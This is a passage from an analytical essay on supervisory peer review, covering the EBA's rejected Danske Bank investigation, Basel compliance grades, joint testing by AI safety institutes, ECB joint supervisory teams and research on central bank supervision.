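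The EBA chair's letter to the Commission, *Request to investigate a possible breach of Union law under Article 17* (2019), gives the reasons. A number of members acknowledged that "with the benefit of hindsight there were failings" but didn't think they amounted to a breach. Many also considered the duties in the directives not "clear and unconditional". If a law requires two supervisors to cooperate closely but doesn't specify how often they must talk or what they must send, it is hard to tell when they have broken it. Some members also objected to using this procedure for events so long ago, under laws the EU had since replaced.

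The EBA's minutes, *Board of Supervisors meeting* (2019), record further objections. Members worried that the draft judged old conduct by current standards and relied too heavily on warnings from a country outside the EU. Many thought the two authorities had cooperated well. Some suggested a peer review or a "lessons learned" report instead, either of which could have criticised the supervision without calling it illegal. The draft's one supporter replied that the procedure was not meant to punish and led only to recommendations for better supervision.

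The legal objections are reasonable, and a court might have agreed with some of them. But according to the minutes, several members also observed that other supervisors could face criticism if their own banks had failed or had broken the rules on a large scale. Anyone who voted for the draft would have helped create a standard that could later apply to their own authority.

The EBA kept the votes secret until October 2021. MLex's *Danske laundering probe saw Danish, Estonian supervisors vote on their own case* (2021) gives the result.

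| Vote | Number | Authorities |
|---|---|---|
| For the draft | 1 | France |
| Against | 13 | Denmark, Estonia, Belgium, Cyprus, Czechia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Slovakia, Sweden |
| Abstained or absent | 14 | All others |

Twelve of the last group abstained, including Germany, Ireland and the United Kingdom, according to Vixio's *Estonia And Denmark Regulators Helped Vote Down EBA’s Proposal* (2021). The panel's six national members also sat on the board. Only France voted for the draft, so at least five of the six didn't vote for their own panel's recommendation. They may have honestly changed their minds. Some panel members complained at the meeting that the panel had played so little part in assessing the Danish and Estonian replies.

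Panel members may also have come under pressure. The European Court of Auditors found "written evidence of attempts to lobby panel members" while the panel was still deliberating. EU law forbade anyone to try to influence board members, but the EBA's procedure gave no guidance on whether panel members could accept approaches from colleagues. The auditors didn't show that the lobbying changed anyone's vote, but they concluded that national supervisors were too dominant in the EBA and that the 2020 reform had not fixed the main problems.

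Denmark's supervisor, the Danish FSA (2019), maintained that it had followed EU law and that this procedure was the wrong way to judge events from 2007 to 2014. In a later statement, it said that the board had rejected the draft because the EBA's staff had not taken enough account of the evidence in the Danish and Estonian replies. It added that it had voted in line with the rules and that neither its vote nor Estonia's had been decisive. It was right that the two votes were not decisive, because without them the draft would still have lost by eleven to one. After the votes became public, the Danish FSA's director general, Jesper Berg, told MLex that the "massive vote against the proposal" showed there had been no breach. His claim is too strong, since half of the authorities voted neither way and a vote among colleagues is weak evidence on a point of law.

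Berg also had a seat on the EBA's smaller management board, and the Board of Supervisors approved a second term for him at the same two-day meeting. This shows how close the people judging the case were to the people under investigation, though nothing about it was improper.

In the February 2022 *Decision on the European Banking Authority’s refusal to grant public access*, the European Ombudsman took the view that the Danish and Estonian members should not have voted. The EBA replied that the rules at the time gave it no way to exclude them. Since January 2020, members with a conflict of interest have had to stay out of the discussion and the vote. This rule is an improvement, but it wouldn't have saved the draft, because the other eleven opponents could easily have forced a board meeting, where a draft with one supporter would also have failed.

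The board did find a breach of EU law in the other money-laundering case that the EBA investigated in those years. In July 2018 it adopted a recommendation addressed to Malta's financial intelligence unit over its supervision of Pilatus Bank. Malta's seat on the board belonged to a different authority, so the board was willing to condemn an authority that was not one of its members.

The Danske vote also affected later cases. The auditors examined two other Commission requests about money laundering. The EBA took 13 months to reject one and 26 months to reject the other, and in both cases it cited the earlier decision as a reason an investigation was unlikely to succeed.

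### Forty reviews without a verdict

The EBA had more success with a quieter approach. Between 2018 and 2024, its staff led reviews of all 40 authorities responsible for keeping money laundering out of banks in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Experts from national authorities took part, but these were not formal peer reviews either. The staff examined each authority in depth, recommended improvements where they saw a need, and later checked what it had done about them. The EBA's *Final Report on Competent Authorities’ Approaches* (2025) covers the authorities' strategies, inspection plans, manuals and tools, and their cooperation with other bodies at home and abroad.

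The EBA announced the results in *Anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism supervision of banks* (2025), reporting "significant progress". Most authorities now had a strategy for this work, plans aimed at the riskiest banks, and manuals to keep their examiners consistent. In several cases, work on the recommendations was still under way, and some countries needed to improve cooperation between their money-laundering supervisors and those responsible for banks' soundness.

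These reviews probably worked better than the Danske investigation because an authority had less reason to fight them. Nobody was deciding whether it had broken the law, so it could admit that its inspection manual was poor and get help writing a better one. The other authorities did not vote on the outcome, so there was no vote to lobby over. The reviews also covered current practice, which an authority can change, while the Danske case concerned decisions up to twelve years old. And every authority was reviewed in turn, so being reviewed did not imply wrongdoing.

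The evidence that the reviews caused the progress is fairly weak. The EBA was reporting on the success of its own project, just before it handed this work over to the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority. During the same years, the Danske scandal embarrassed governments and the EU tightened its laws. By April 2019, Denmark had already given its supervisor considerably more staff and money, and the number of inspections had multiplied. Denmark would surely have done much of this without any review. The EBA also measured mainly what supervisors had put in place, such as manuals and plans. These ought to reduce money laundering, but a supervisor with an excellent manual can still miss a case like Danske.

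Better evidence may be possible because the EBA spread the reviews over several years. A researcher could compare the authorities it reviewed early with those it had not yet reviewed. If inspections improved in the first group before they improved in the second, that would be evidence that the reviews helped. This comparison would require data on individual authorities, but the EBA's published summaries mostly describe failings without naming the authorities responsible.

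In the same month, the EBA published a less favourable report, its last on the colleges in which supervisors exchange information about money laundering at cross-border banks. Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA final report on AML/CFT colleges* describes limited progress on two earlier priorities. For instance, most supervisors had still not adapted their colleges to each bank's level of risk. The favourable report on the 40 authorities is somewhat more believable because the EBA was evidently willing to publish disappointing results too.

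### The Basel Committee's grades

Peers can be blunt when they have a clear text to judge by. Since 2012, the Basel Committee has assessed whether its members' banking rules match the standards they all agreed to. A team of officials from other countries compares the national rules with the Basel text, clause by clause, and proposes one of four grades, from "compliant" to "non-compliant". The Committee publishes the grade and names the country.

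In December 2014 the Basel Committee graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-worst grade. Of the 14 parts of the rules it reviewed, eight were compliant and four largely compliant. The rules on derivatives received the lowest grade; the EU had exempted banks from a capital charge on many of their contracts with companies, pension funds and governments.

Both the standard and the national rules were in writing before the Basel assessment began, so the assessors didn't need to establish what an official knew in 2010 or read a confidential file. Countries could also improve their grade by correcting faults before a cut-off date. Several rewrote parts of their rules during an assessment. These changes addressed specific criticisms and came within months, so they are better evidence of an effect than the EBA has for its 40 reviews.

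A bad grade doesn't always get a rule changed, though. The EU kept its exemption for derivatives, and in 2023 and 2025 the EBA was still publishing peer reviews of how supervisors handled one part of it. The assessments also cover only the rules, so a country could adopt the full Basel text and get the top grade even if its supervisor then ignored half of it.

### What the AI institutes have compared

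The AI institutes' Network has so far done joint testing. In a November 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, a freely available model from Meta. The tests covered general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether the model stuck to a given text or made things up. Small differences in method affected the scores, even with the same model and similar questions.

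It is easy to see how this happens. Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of breaking into a test computer each time it tries. An institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 20%. An institute that allows ten attempts and counts any success will report

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

Both figures are correct, but a minister who saw only one of them could easily get the wrong idea of the danger.

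In a second exercise in early 2025, institutes from nine members tested two open models, one from Mistral and one from Google, in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as violent crime and privacy and checked whether the models refused the harmful ones. Safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. So did the reliability of the scoring, because the AI model that graded the answers didn't always agree with human readers. Institutes largely worked in their own languages, so it is hard to tell whether a difference between, say, French and Korean came from the model, the translation or the strictness of the human scorers.

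The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on hacking. The participants wrote in their report that they were mainly interested in problems of method, and less in how well the models did.

The Network's first best-practice document, completed in July 2026, turns some of these lessons into advice. According to the AI Security Institute, evaluators should pay attention to model settings as well as scoring rules to keep results comparable. The document also covers how to keep proper logs and track down common faults. It complements existing guidance from NIST, and members plan to agree on further advice, particularly on agents.

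All this should make the institutes' results easier to compare, but nobody has yet assessed how an institute behaves. The participants in the joint exercises didn't check whether any of them had softened a report or chosen easy questions. The exercises also gave them little reason to do those things. Most of the models were already public, so no institute risked losing early access by reporting a bad result.

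### What a real review would examine

A peer review of an AI institute would have to start with its files. Reviewers might choose three or four evaluations from the past year, including at least one that tested an unreleased model, and follow each from the first plan to the final report.

| Subject | Evidence the reviewers would need | What should worry them |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tests | Planning notes, including tests the institute considered and dropped | It dropped the tests most likely to embarrass a developer |
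| Quality of testing | Logs and transcripts, with a sample to score again | A second scoring gives very different results |
| Reporting | Drafts, and comments from the developer and the government | A serious finding disappeared without a technical reason |
| Equal treatment | Files on similar domestic and foreign models | Similar results led to different conclusions |
| Warnings | The dates when staff found a serious flaw and whom they told | Weeks of unexplained delay |
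| Independence | Access agreements, budgets and staff's declared interests | A developer can end access after a critical report |

The Network already has the beginnings of a standard for the quality of testing. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute listed the points on which the Network's members agreed, and several would convert easily into yes-or-no questions like the EBA's, such as whether somebody read through transcripts to look for errors. The members have agreed on hardly anything about the other subjects, and they would have to do so before a review began. Otherwise an institute with a bad grade could object that its duties had never been clear, as the colleagues of the Danish and Estonian supervisors did.

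A review of the EU's AI Office should go further, because the Office has powers that it could fail to use. To detect forbearance, reviewers could check the Office's files for when staff concluded that a developer was breaking the rules and how long the Office then took to act. Peers would be hard to find, because no other member of the Network enforces rules on the most advanced models. National data protection authorities or bank supervisors might be better at reviewing enforcement than other AI institutes.

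The Network has no staff to chair a review, and Britain, which coordinates it, could hardly chair a review of its own institute. Every member might accept an outsider as chair, such as a retired auditor. The Danske vote is a good argument for keeping the members out of the final decision. The review team could publish its own report with the institute's reply attached, leaving out anything too dangerous to release. Developers would have to agree to let foreign officials read confidential material about their models, perhaps only on the institute's premises, and some would probably refuse.

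The EBA's two-year wait before a follow-up would be too long for AI. The American center has changed its name and leadership since early 2025, so a review of its independence done then would be a poor guide to its independence today. A short annual review of a few recent evaluations would be more useful than a thorough one every five years.

The American center seems unlikely to agree to any of this soon, given its duty to guard against foreign rules on American technology. Britain and Canada could begin without it. They already plan to explore staff exchanges, and each could let the other read the files behind one finished evaluation. Two friendly institutes may well be too lenient with each other, so a third reviewer from Japan or France, with less reason to be lenient, would make the result more credible.

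## How joint supervisory teams work

In a joint supervisory team, examiners from several countries work on a bank together while the decision is still open, whereas peer reviewers read another authority's files after it has made its decisions. For UniCredit, staff of the ECB, the Bank of Italy and the German authorities use the same documents and prepare one draft decision. If the ECB adopts it, the bank has to comply.

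Two laws govern the teams, and the ECB's *Legal Framework for Banking Supervision* (2026) reprints both. EU governments adopted the SSM Regulation in October 2013 under a treaty article that lets them give the ECB specific supervisory tasks. The ECB adopted the SSM Framework Regulation in April 2014, which covers working details such as who appoints team members and how long a bank has to answer a draft decision.

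### Which banks have a team

Every significant bank or banking group has its own team. Under the SSM Regulation, a bank normally counts as significant if it meets any of these conditions:

- Its assets exceed €30 billion.
- Its assets exceed 20% of its country's GDP, unless they are below €5 billion.
- Its national supervisor considers it important to the domestic economy, and the ECB agrees after its own assessment.
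- It is one of the three most significant banks in its country.
- It has requested or received money directly from the euro area's rescue funds.

The ECB may also classify a bank as significant if it has subsidiaries in several participating countries and does much of its business across borders.

Under the thresholds that governments negotiated, a bank's size relative to its country's economy matters. A bank with assets of €6 billion in a country with a GDP of €20 billion comes under the ECB, because its assets are 30% of GDP. In Germany the same bank would normally stay with the national supervisor. The ECB can also take over supervision of any smaller bank when it thinks consistent standards require it. It had used this power for the Lithuania-based European holding company of Revolut, the online bank. By the 2025 review, Revolut had grown enough to qualify under the GDP rule, according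 to the ECB's annual report (2026).

On 1 January 2026, the ECB directly supervised 112 banks. Takeovers keep reducing the number. In September 2025, for example, Monte dei Paschi bought control of Mediobanca, another Italian bank that the ECB supervised directly. In the third quarter of 2025, national supervisors were responsible for 1,828 smaller banks, which together held about 15% of the banking system's assets. More than three-quarters of these smaller banks were in Germany and Austria.

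### Who sits on a team

The ECB sets up each team and decides its composition, but national supervisors choose which of their own staff to send. The Framework Regulation lets the ECB require a change if it thinks a choice is unsuitable. A national examiner can belong to several teams at once. National central banks that help supervise a bank can also send staff, even if another authority is formally the national supervisor.

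A coordinator from the ECB leads the team. Any national authority that sends more than one person names one of them as sub-coordinator. The ECB's *Joint Supervisory Teams* explains that sub-coordinators look after particular subjects or countries and, in the larger teams, join the coordinator in a "core" group that divides up the work. For UniCredit, one sub-coordinator might cover the German business and another the group's liquidity.

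Bulgaria's entry into the system shows how the teams fit a bank's structure. When Bulgaria began cooperating closely with the ECB in October 2020, three of its significant banks were subsidiaries of Belgian, Greek and Italian groups that already had teams, so Bulgarian supervisors joined those teams. A fourth, DSK Bank, belonged to a Hungarian group outside the system, so the ECB created a new team for it. Until Bulgaria joined the euro in January 2026, the ECB had to send instructions to the Bulgarian National Bank, which issued the decisions. The ECB now addresses Bulgarian banks directly.

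### A coordinator from another country

The coordinator generally comes from a country other than the bank's. An Italian in charge of UniCredit's team might have trained at the Bank of Italy, hope to return there, and have friends whose firms borrow from UniCredit. Such ties could make even an honest coordinator lenient, and a Finn would probably have fewer of them.

At first, some coordinators had the same nationality as the bank they supervised, as the ECB (2017) acknowledged in a letter to Sven Giegold, a member of the European Parliament. The ECB began phasing out these cases in June 2016 and expected the last to end by August 2017. The Framework Regulation requires only that the coordinator belong to the ECB's staff, so the rule against shared nationality is the ECB's own policy.

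Coordinators also change banks every three to five years, to keep them from becoming too close to the people they supervise. But a large bank may take a year or two to understand, so a coordinator may have to leave soon after coming to understand it. Other team members rotate too, but national staff can work on the same bank again at their home authority. A new coordinator is therefore likely to rely on them, which may give the home authority more influence than its formal position in the team suggests.

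Foreign coordinators and rotation offer little protection against an examiner who hopes for a job at the bank. The ECB has separate rules for this risk. Among staff who resigned in 2025, it temporarily barred one from taking a new job. In six other cases, it took precautions such as moving people to different work or cutting off their access to files.

### One decision from start to finish

Suppose a Spanish bank with a Portuguese subsidiary has lent heavily to office developers. It has set aside €200 million for losses on these loans, but its joint supervisory team suspects this is too little.

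The work starts with a plan for the coming year. The ECB and the national authorities decide together which banks to inspect, based on common priorities and each bank's risks. The team helps prepare its bank's examination programme, which goes to the Supervisory Board, which runs the ECB's supervision. By the end of the year, the bank receives a simplified version listing the activities that will need its involvement. In this case, the plan includes an inspection of the bank's property loans.

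Meanwhile, the team studies the bank's regular reports and can demand more data. The SSM Regulation requires the bank to answer even if the information is normally covered by professional secrecy. The ECB must share what it receives directly from the bank with the national authorities concerned, and those authorities must send the ECB whatever it needs, including the results of their own inspections. The Spanish and Portuguese supervisors therefore don't depend on each other's summaries, as they might under a memorandum of understanding.

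A separate inspection team then visits the bank. The team can enter the bank's offices, copy records and question staff, and it may arrive unannounced if the inspection requires it. Spanish officials have a right to take part and a duty to help. If Spanish law requires a court's permission, the judge may check that the ECB's order is genuine and that any use of force is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not review whether the inspection is necessary. The bank can't delay the inspection by demanding a hearing, because the right to a hearing does not apply to investigations.

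The ECB launched 163 of these inspections in 2025, including 40 on credit risk, and 77 investigations of banks' internal models. Inspections and model investigations led to almost 63% of the new measures the ECB asked banks to take that year. Many such measures are recommendations that never become formal decisions.

In the example, the inspectors conclude that the bank should have set aside €500 million. The joint supervisory team drafts a decision requiring it to deduct the missing €300 million when it calculates its capital. Before the ECB can adopt the decision, the bank must have a chance to comment on the facts, the objections and the legal grounds, normally in writing within two weeks. The bank can see most of the ECB's file, but not confidential papers, which may include letters between the ECB and the Spanish supervisor. The ECB cannot rely on an objection that the bank had no chance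 to answer. If waiting would seriously damage the financial system, the ECB may decide first and hear the bank afterwards.

The Supervisory Board has 27 voting members: a chair, a vice-chair, four other ECB representatives and one member for each of the 21 participating countries. It decides by simple majority, and the chair breaks ties. The Spanish member has a vote but no veto. The board takes most decisions in writing, usually allowing members at least five working days to respond, but holds a discussion instead if three voting members ask for one.

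National supervisors hold 21 of the 27 votes, so this board is rather like the EBA board that rejected the Danske Bank draft. Members of both boards must act in the interest of the EU as a whole. But this board's decision is about a bank, so a member can vote to make the Spanish bank hold more capital without declaring that the Spanish supervisor broke the law. The draft also comes from a team led by the ECB, and the board handles so many cases that each member will regularly see colleagues vote on banks from his or her own country.

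The Supervisory Board's draft then goes to the Governing Council, which consists of the ECB's executive board and the heads of the euro area's national central banks. The draft takes effect unless the Council objects within a set period of up to ten working days, or up to 48 hours in an emergency. The Council must explain any objection in writing, particularly any concern about monetary policy. If the national supervisors concerned disagree over an objection, a mediation panel, which had no cases in 2025, tries to settle the matter.

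Most decisions are more routine than this one. The ECB took 2,549 decisions on particular banks in 2025. Heads of its departments adopted 1,395 of them under delegated powers, and the other 1,154 went through the Supervisory Board and the Governing Council. Almost half of all the decisions concerned whether a person was fit to help run a bank, and only 4% came from the annual review of banks' risks and capital.

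### Appeals

The Spanish bank can ask the Administrative Board of Review, whose five members come from outside the ECB and the national supervisors, to review the decision. The bank has a month to apply, and the board has up to two months to give an opinion. In the meantime the decision normally stays in force.

The board's opinion isn't binding, but the Supervisory Board must take it into account and then submit a new draft, which may be identical to the old one. The bank can also go to the EU's Court of Justice, whose judgment binds the ECB.

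The review board gave 44 opinions from 2014 to 2025, according to the ECB. It proposed keeping the decision's substance in 24 cases and changing, replacing or withdrawing the decision or improving its reasoning in 12. It found the other eight requests inadmissible. All five opinions in 2025 favoured the ECB. Banks have appealed against few of the ECB's thousands of decisions, which suggests that they accept most of them. Many of the decisions approve something the bank requested. Some banks may also prefer not to challenge a supervisor they will deal with for years.

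### One decision or several

The Spanish and Portuguese supervisors could have discussed the same property loans in a supervisory college, but they might have disagreed, and each would have kept its own powers over its part of the group. Members of the joint supervisory team have no such separate powers. They debate a single draft, and if they can't agree, the coordinator's superiors and the Supervisory Board can settle the question.

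The Portuguese examiner also has less reason to exaggerate, because colleagues can check the same loan file. The problem Holthausen and Rønde describe, in which supervisors send reports that nobody can verify, should therefore be much smaller inside a team, though a national examiner may still know things that aren't in any file.

Colleges still exist for banks that also operate outside the system. UniCredit has subsidiaries in countries such as Czechia and Hungary, so the ECB chairs a college that includes those countries' supervisors. The Bank of Italy may attend as an observer. If a bank's home supervisor is outside the system, as with the Hungarian owner of DSK Bank, the ECB joins the college as an ordinary member when it supervises the bank's subsidiary inside the system.

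### What stayed with national supervisors

The division of work depends partly on the bank's size and partly on the task.

| Task | Significant banks | Smaller banks |
|---|---|---|
| Granting a banking licence | ECB, on a national proposal | ECB, on a national proposal |
| Approving a major new shareholder | ECB, on a national proposal | ECB, on a national proposal |
| Supervising capital, liquidity and management | ECB, through the joint team | National supervisor, under the ECB's general instructions |
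| Setting extra capital buffers against risks to the whole economy | National authority; the ECB can set them higher | National authority; the ECB can set them higher |
| Preventing money laundering | National authority | National authority |
| Protecting consumers | National authority | National authority |

For smaller banks, the national supervisor makes the decisions but must tell the ECB about important procedures and send it important drafts for comment. The ECB can ask for further work or, as with Revolut, take over supervision of the bank. It necessarily knows each of these banks in less detail than it knows UniCredit.

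The division of responsibility is most awkward for money laundering. A joint supervisory team may notice suspicious business but has to leave investigating it to a national authority. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1620* (2024) partly changes this by giving the new Anti-Money Laundering Authority its own joint supervisory teams for selected financial firms. Members of these teams follow the instructions of a coordinator from the Authority. EU legislators evidently thought the ECB's arrangement worked well enough to copy.

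### Two employers

A Bank of Italy examiner on UniCredit's team takes instructions from the ECB coordinator but remains an employee of the Bank of Italy, which decides on pay and promotion. The Italian sub-coordinator may also give instructions, provided they don't conflict with the coordinator's. The Framework Regulation leaves the examiner's duties at the Bank of Italy intact, so the coordinator's authority over the team's work doesn't settle what happens when the Bank of Italy needs the examiner for other work. The ECB and the national authorities have to agree on how many staff the teams can use.

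The coordinator is often best placed to judge the examiner's work, but the employer may be hundreds of miles away and see little of it. In May 2019, the ECB adopted principles for setting objectives and sharing feedback within the teams, replacing a 2017 decision. Feedback probably helps, but an ambitious examiner still has good reason to care more about the employer's opinion than the coordinator's.

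This dependence on national staff was a central criticism in the European Court of Auditors' first audit of the system, published in 2016. The auditors found that the ECB had too little control over the composition and skills of its teams. Its own staff rarely led on-site inspections, and most inspectors came from the bank's home country, which makes a foreign coordinator less of a safeguard. The audit covered the system's first years, though, and the ECB's *Supervisory Manual* (2024) reflects a 2020 restructuring that, among other things, gave on-site inspections their own department.

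Joint supervisory teams need national staff for their local knowledge as well as to make up for examiners the ECB has failed to hire. National staff know the local property market, the courts and often the bank's history, and they can read the files. A bank may write to the ECB in any official EU language, and 32 of the 113 groups the ECB supervised in January 2025 had asked for formal decisions in a language other than English. Even a bank that accepts decisions in English will have loan contracts in a local language such as Greek or Portuguese. A coordinator who cannot read them has to trust a translation or a colleague, usually one from the bank's own country. The policy of appointing foreign coordinators therefore makes national examiners more necessary.

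### One team, several national laws

The ECB applies EU regulations directly. But many banking rules come from directives, which each country writes into its own law, and the ECB has to apply the national version. UniCredit's team may therefore need Italian law for the parent company and German law for HypoVereinsbank. Some supervisory powers also exist only in national law. The ECB may have to instruct a national authority to use such a power on its behalf, and the bank may dispute whether the ECB can use it. One of the five cases before the review board in 2025 concerned measures based on national law.

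The ECB can reduce these differences only where the law leaves supervisors a choice. It has issued common policies on how to use those choices, last updated in July 2025. It also spent its first years making the national authorities' methods more alike. Every team now uses the same annual review to score its bank's business model, management and main risks on a common scale and to set the bank's extra capital requirement. The ECB can therefore compare a Spanish bank's score with a German bank's, which was hard when each authority had its own method. However, a flaw in the common method can affect every team's reviews at once, whereas 20 national methods would probably have different flaws.

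### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

By the early 2020s, banks and supervisors were complaining more about the amount of work the common method required than about inconsistent methods. The ECB began reforming the common method in 2024, after a review by outside experts. Teams no longer have to examine every risk in full each year and can concentrate on the worst ones. In 2025 the ECB finished its annual decisions six weeks earlier than before.

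A wider reform began that year, drawing on a survey by some of the national authorities and on suggestions from banks. Inspections are to become shorter and more targeted in 2026, with briefer reports and better coordination between inspection teams. Simple requests, such as low-risk changes to a bank's capital, go through a faster procedure. A bank can also report online that it has corrected a minor fault, which lets the team close the matter sooner. The ECB and national authorities are also trying to create a common "supervisory culture", in which staff from different authorities work as one team and take responsibility for their decisions. The teams' legal structure remains the same.

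Freeing examiners from minor matters should help them find serious ones, but a supervisor that wanted to be more lenient could make many of the same changes. The number of new measures that the ECB imposed or recommended fell in 2025. The total alone doesn't show whether banks had fewer faults, teams ignored trivial ones, or teams were less strict.

The ECB is developing a way to evaluate its own work that could help. When a team plans an activity, it is now expected to write down what effect it wants to have on the bank and how it could measure that effect. For the Spanish bank, the aim might be more accurate estimates of losses on office loans, which the team could later compare with actual losses. This would be a much better test than counting measures or weeks saved, though property loans can take years to go bad.

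## What central supervision changed at the banks

The ECB has only recently started to evaluate its own work, but economists have studied central supervision since about the time it began. They generally expected it to be stricter than national supervision, and several also expected drawbacks. The evidence so far partly supports both expectations.

### What theory predicted

A local supervisor is close to the bank and knows the market, so it can inspect the bank cheaply, but it ignores losses abroad. In a model published in 2019, the economist Jean-Edouard Colliard weighs the savings from local inspection against those losses. Suppose a local inspection costs €1 million and an equally thorough one from the centre costs €3 million. For a savings bank whose customers all live in one region, the extra €2 million is wasted, because there are no foreign losses to prevent. For a bank with business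 in ten countries, it is worth spending if it prevents more than €2 million of losses abroad.

In Colliard's model, a central supervisor should have more say over a bank the more its losses would fall on other countries. Central supervision also encourages banks to expand abroad, which strengthens the case for supervising them centrally. Countries can get stuck with national supervisors and national banks even when they would be better off with a central supervisor and international banks. The euro area follows this logic only roughly, because it decides which banks to supervise centrally mainly by size, and a large bank may do nearly all its business at home.

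Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez looked at what happens when the centre decides but local staff collect the information. In the earlier example, the home authority wanted to step in only if the chance of failure exceeded 50%, because stepping in costs the home country €4 billion and a failure costs it €8 billion. A supervisor that counted all losses would step in above 20%. Before an inspection, there is a 70% chance that the bank is healthy, with a 5% risk of failure; a 25% chance that it is shaky, with a 35% risk; and a 5% chance that it is close to failing, with a 60% risk. The average risk is about 15%, so neither supervisor would act without an inspection.

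To the home authority, stepping in at a nearly finished bank is worth 60% × €8 billion − €4 billion = €0.8 billion. Stepping in at a shaky one is worth 35% × €8 billion − €4 billion = −€1.2 billion. If the home authority makes the decision, it acts only in the first case, and an inspection is worth

5% × €0.8 billion = €40 million.

If the centre decides, it will act in both cases, and to the home authority the inspection is worth

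5% × €0.8 billion − 25% × €1.2 billion = −€260 million.

So a home authority that would have inspected the bank thoroughly for its own purposes now has a reason to be less thorough. Central supervision can still reduce risk if the central supervisor's strictness outweighs the loss of information. Joint teams should reduce that loss, though not where nearly all the examiners come from the home authority.

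Banks can respond to central supervision by changing how they expand abroad. *Multinational Banks and Supranational Supervision* (Calzolari, Colliard and Lóránth, 2018) presents a model in which national supervisors monitor an international bank too little because they fail to coordinate. A central supervisor monitors it more, and some banks react by expanding through branches instead of subsidiaries. If UniCredit turned its German subsidiary, HypoVereinsbank, into a branch, the Italian deposit guarantee scheme would become responsible for savers in Munich. Other banks in the model decide not to expand abroad, so a reform meant to integrate Europe's banking markets could leave them more separate.

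Beck and Wagner were similarly cautious in 2016. According to the Systemic Risk Centre, they argued that a global supervisor is not necessarily the best answer to national bias, because cooperation has drawbacks that offset part of its benefit.

### The same borrower at two banks

These predictions are hard to test because the ECB took over the large banks and left the small ones to national supervisors. A simple comparison of the two groups would mostly measure the difference between large and small banks. *Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) avoids much of this problem by comparing what different banks reported about the same borrower.

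Suppose a machine maker in Stuttgart borrows from two banks. In 2013 the first bank gives its loan a risk weight of 40% and the second gives its loan 48%. The first bank then moves to the ECB, while the second stays with the German authorities. By 2016 the first reports 46% and the second 47%. The estimated effect of the move is

(46 − 40) − (47 − 48) = 7 percentage points.

If the machine maker had run into trouble in the meantime, both banks should have raised their weights, and the subtraction would have removed the increase.

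Haselmann and colleagues used quarterly data from the German credit register for 2008 to 2017. They studied the 43 German banks that calculate risk weights with their own statistical models, because supervisors have the most room for judgment at these banks. Of these, 29 moved to ECB supervision and 14 stayed under national supervision.

Risk weights rose by 7.1 percentage points more at the banks that moved to central supervision than at the others. The average weight at the banks that moved had been about 47%, so they needed around 15% more capital for the same loan. On a loan of €10 million, the minimum capital went from roughly €374,000 to €431,000. Their losses on these loans did not rise relative to those at the other banks, so the higher weights reflect a stricter assessment rather than riskier lending.

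The banks also raised their estimates of how likely the borrower was to default, but only by about 4%, so a 2% chance became about 2.1%. This can explain only a small part of the increase in risk weights. Most of the increase presumably came from other inputs, such as the share of a loan the bank expects to lose if the borrower defaults.

When all 43 banks still answered to the German authorities, the large ones reported risk weights 8.2 points lower than the small ones for the same borrower. Their loss rates were 0.6 percentage points higher, although lower risk weights should mean smaller losses. After the ECB took over, Haselmann and colleagues found no significant difference between large and small banks in either risk weights or losses.

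The German authorities had apparently let large banks hold too little capital. Haselmann and colleagues tested whether the authorities did this because they were worried about the local economy. If so, banks with heavy loan losses would also have been treated leniently, but they were not. The economists conclude that the authorities acted out of self-interest, since large banks can offer supervisors better jobs and spend more on lobbying.

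That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The study contains no direct observations of job offers or lobbying. Large banks also tend to use more advanced models, in which the bank estimates more of the inputs itself, and an authority with few specialists might have missed the low figures. A supervisor could also protect a large bank because it lends to many local employers, whether or not the bank is in trouble. The study is good evidence that the favouritism existed but much weaker evidence of the motive. Its conclusion also differs from that of the American study of state and federal examiners, which pointed to local unemployment rather than corruption.

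### Teams with fewer home examiners

A bank that moved to ECB supervision got a new authority with a new method, a foreign coordinator and examiners from several countries, all at the same time. Testing whether the mix of nationalities matters by itself would require comparing banks that all moved to the ECB but whose teams had different mixes.

The system produced something close to this by accident. If a German bank has a subsidiary in France, French examiners join its team. If the subsidiary is in the United States, no American examiners join, because American authorities are outside the system. Haselmann and colleagues compared German banks of similar size and complexity that differed in this way. All had moved to the ECB at the same time and had a foreign coordinator. Banks whose teams had a smaller share of German examiners reported risk weights 2.2 points higher for the same borrower,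 again without any difference in losses.

This is the best available evidence on whether mixing nationalities makes supervision stricter, but the paper describes a key group of banks inconsistently. In the text, Haselmann and colleagues attribute the higher weights to the banks with fewer German examiners. In the note under the results, they define the same group as banks with subsidiaries outside the euro area, which would have had more German examiners. The error is probably in the note, since the text gives the same account several times. If the note were right, the result would point the other way.

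The effect is also surprisingly large, because the share of German examiners differed by only about 3% between the two groups. If that difference raised risk weights by 2.2 points, replacing half the German examiners should have raised them by far more than the 7 points the whole reform produced. Having any foreign examiners at all may matter more than how many there are. A single French official who reads the drafts and can object to them may be enough to change what German colleagues are willing to overlook. But banks with French subsidiaries also differ in their business from banks with American ones, and the comparison can't fully separate the effect of that difference from the effect of the team's composition.

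A second comparison supports the same conclusion. At first, the ECB had so few staff that home authorities supplied nearly everyone on the teams for its smaller banks, and in several cases the coordinator was the only outsider. When Haselmann and colleagues excluded these banks, the estimated rise in risk weights grew from 7.1 to 8.4 points. In balance-sheet data from the whole euro area, banks with properly mixed supervisory teams raised their average risk weight by about 3.2 points more than banks whose teams came mostly from home authorities. These comparisons are less convincing than the first because the banks with mixed teams were also much larger.

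### What the centre may not know

Each bank's model ranks borrowers by their estimated chance of default. If 10 of 100 borrowers eventually default, a model that put those 10 at the top of its list gets a perfect score of 1. A model that ranks borrowers at random scores 0 on average.

| Banks | Score before the move | Score after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed with the German authorities | 0.52 | 0.58 |
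| Moved to the ECB (larger banks with mixed teams) | 0.63 | 0.61 |

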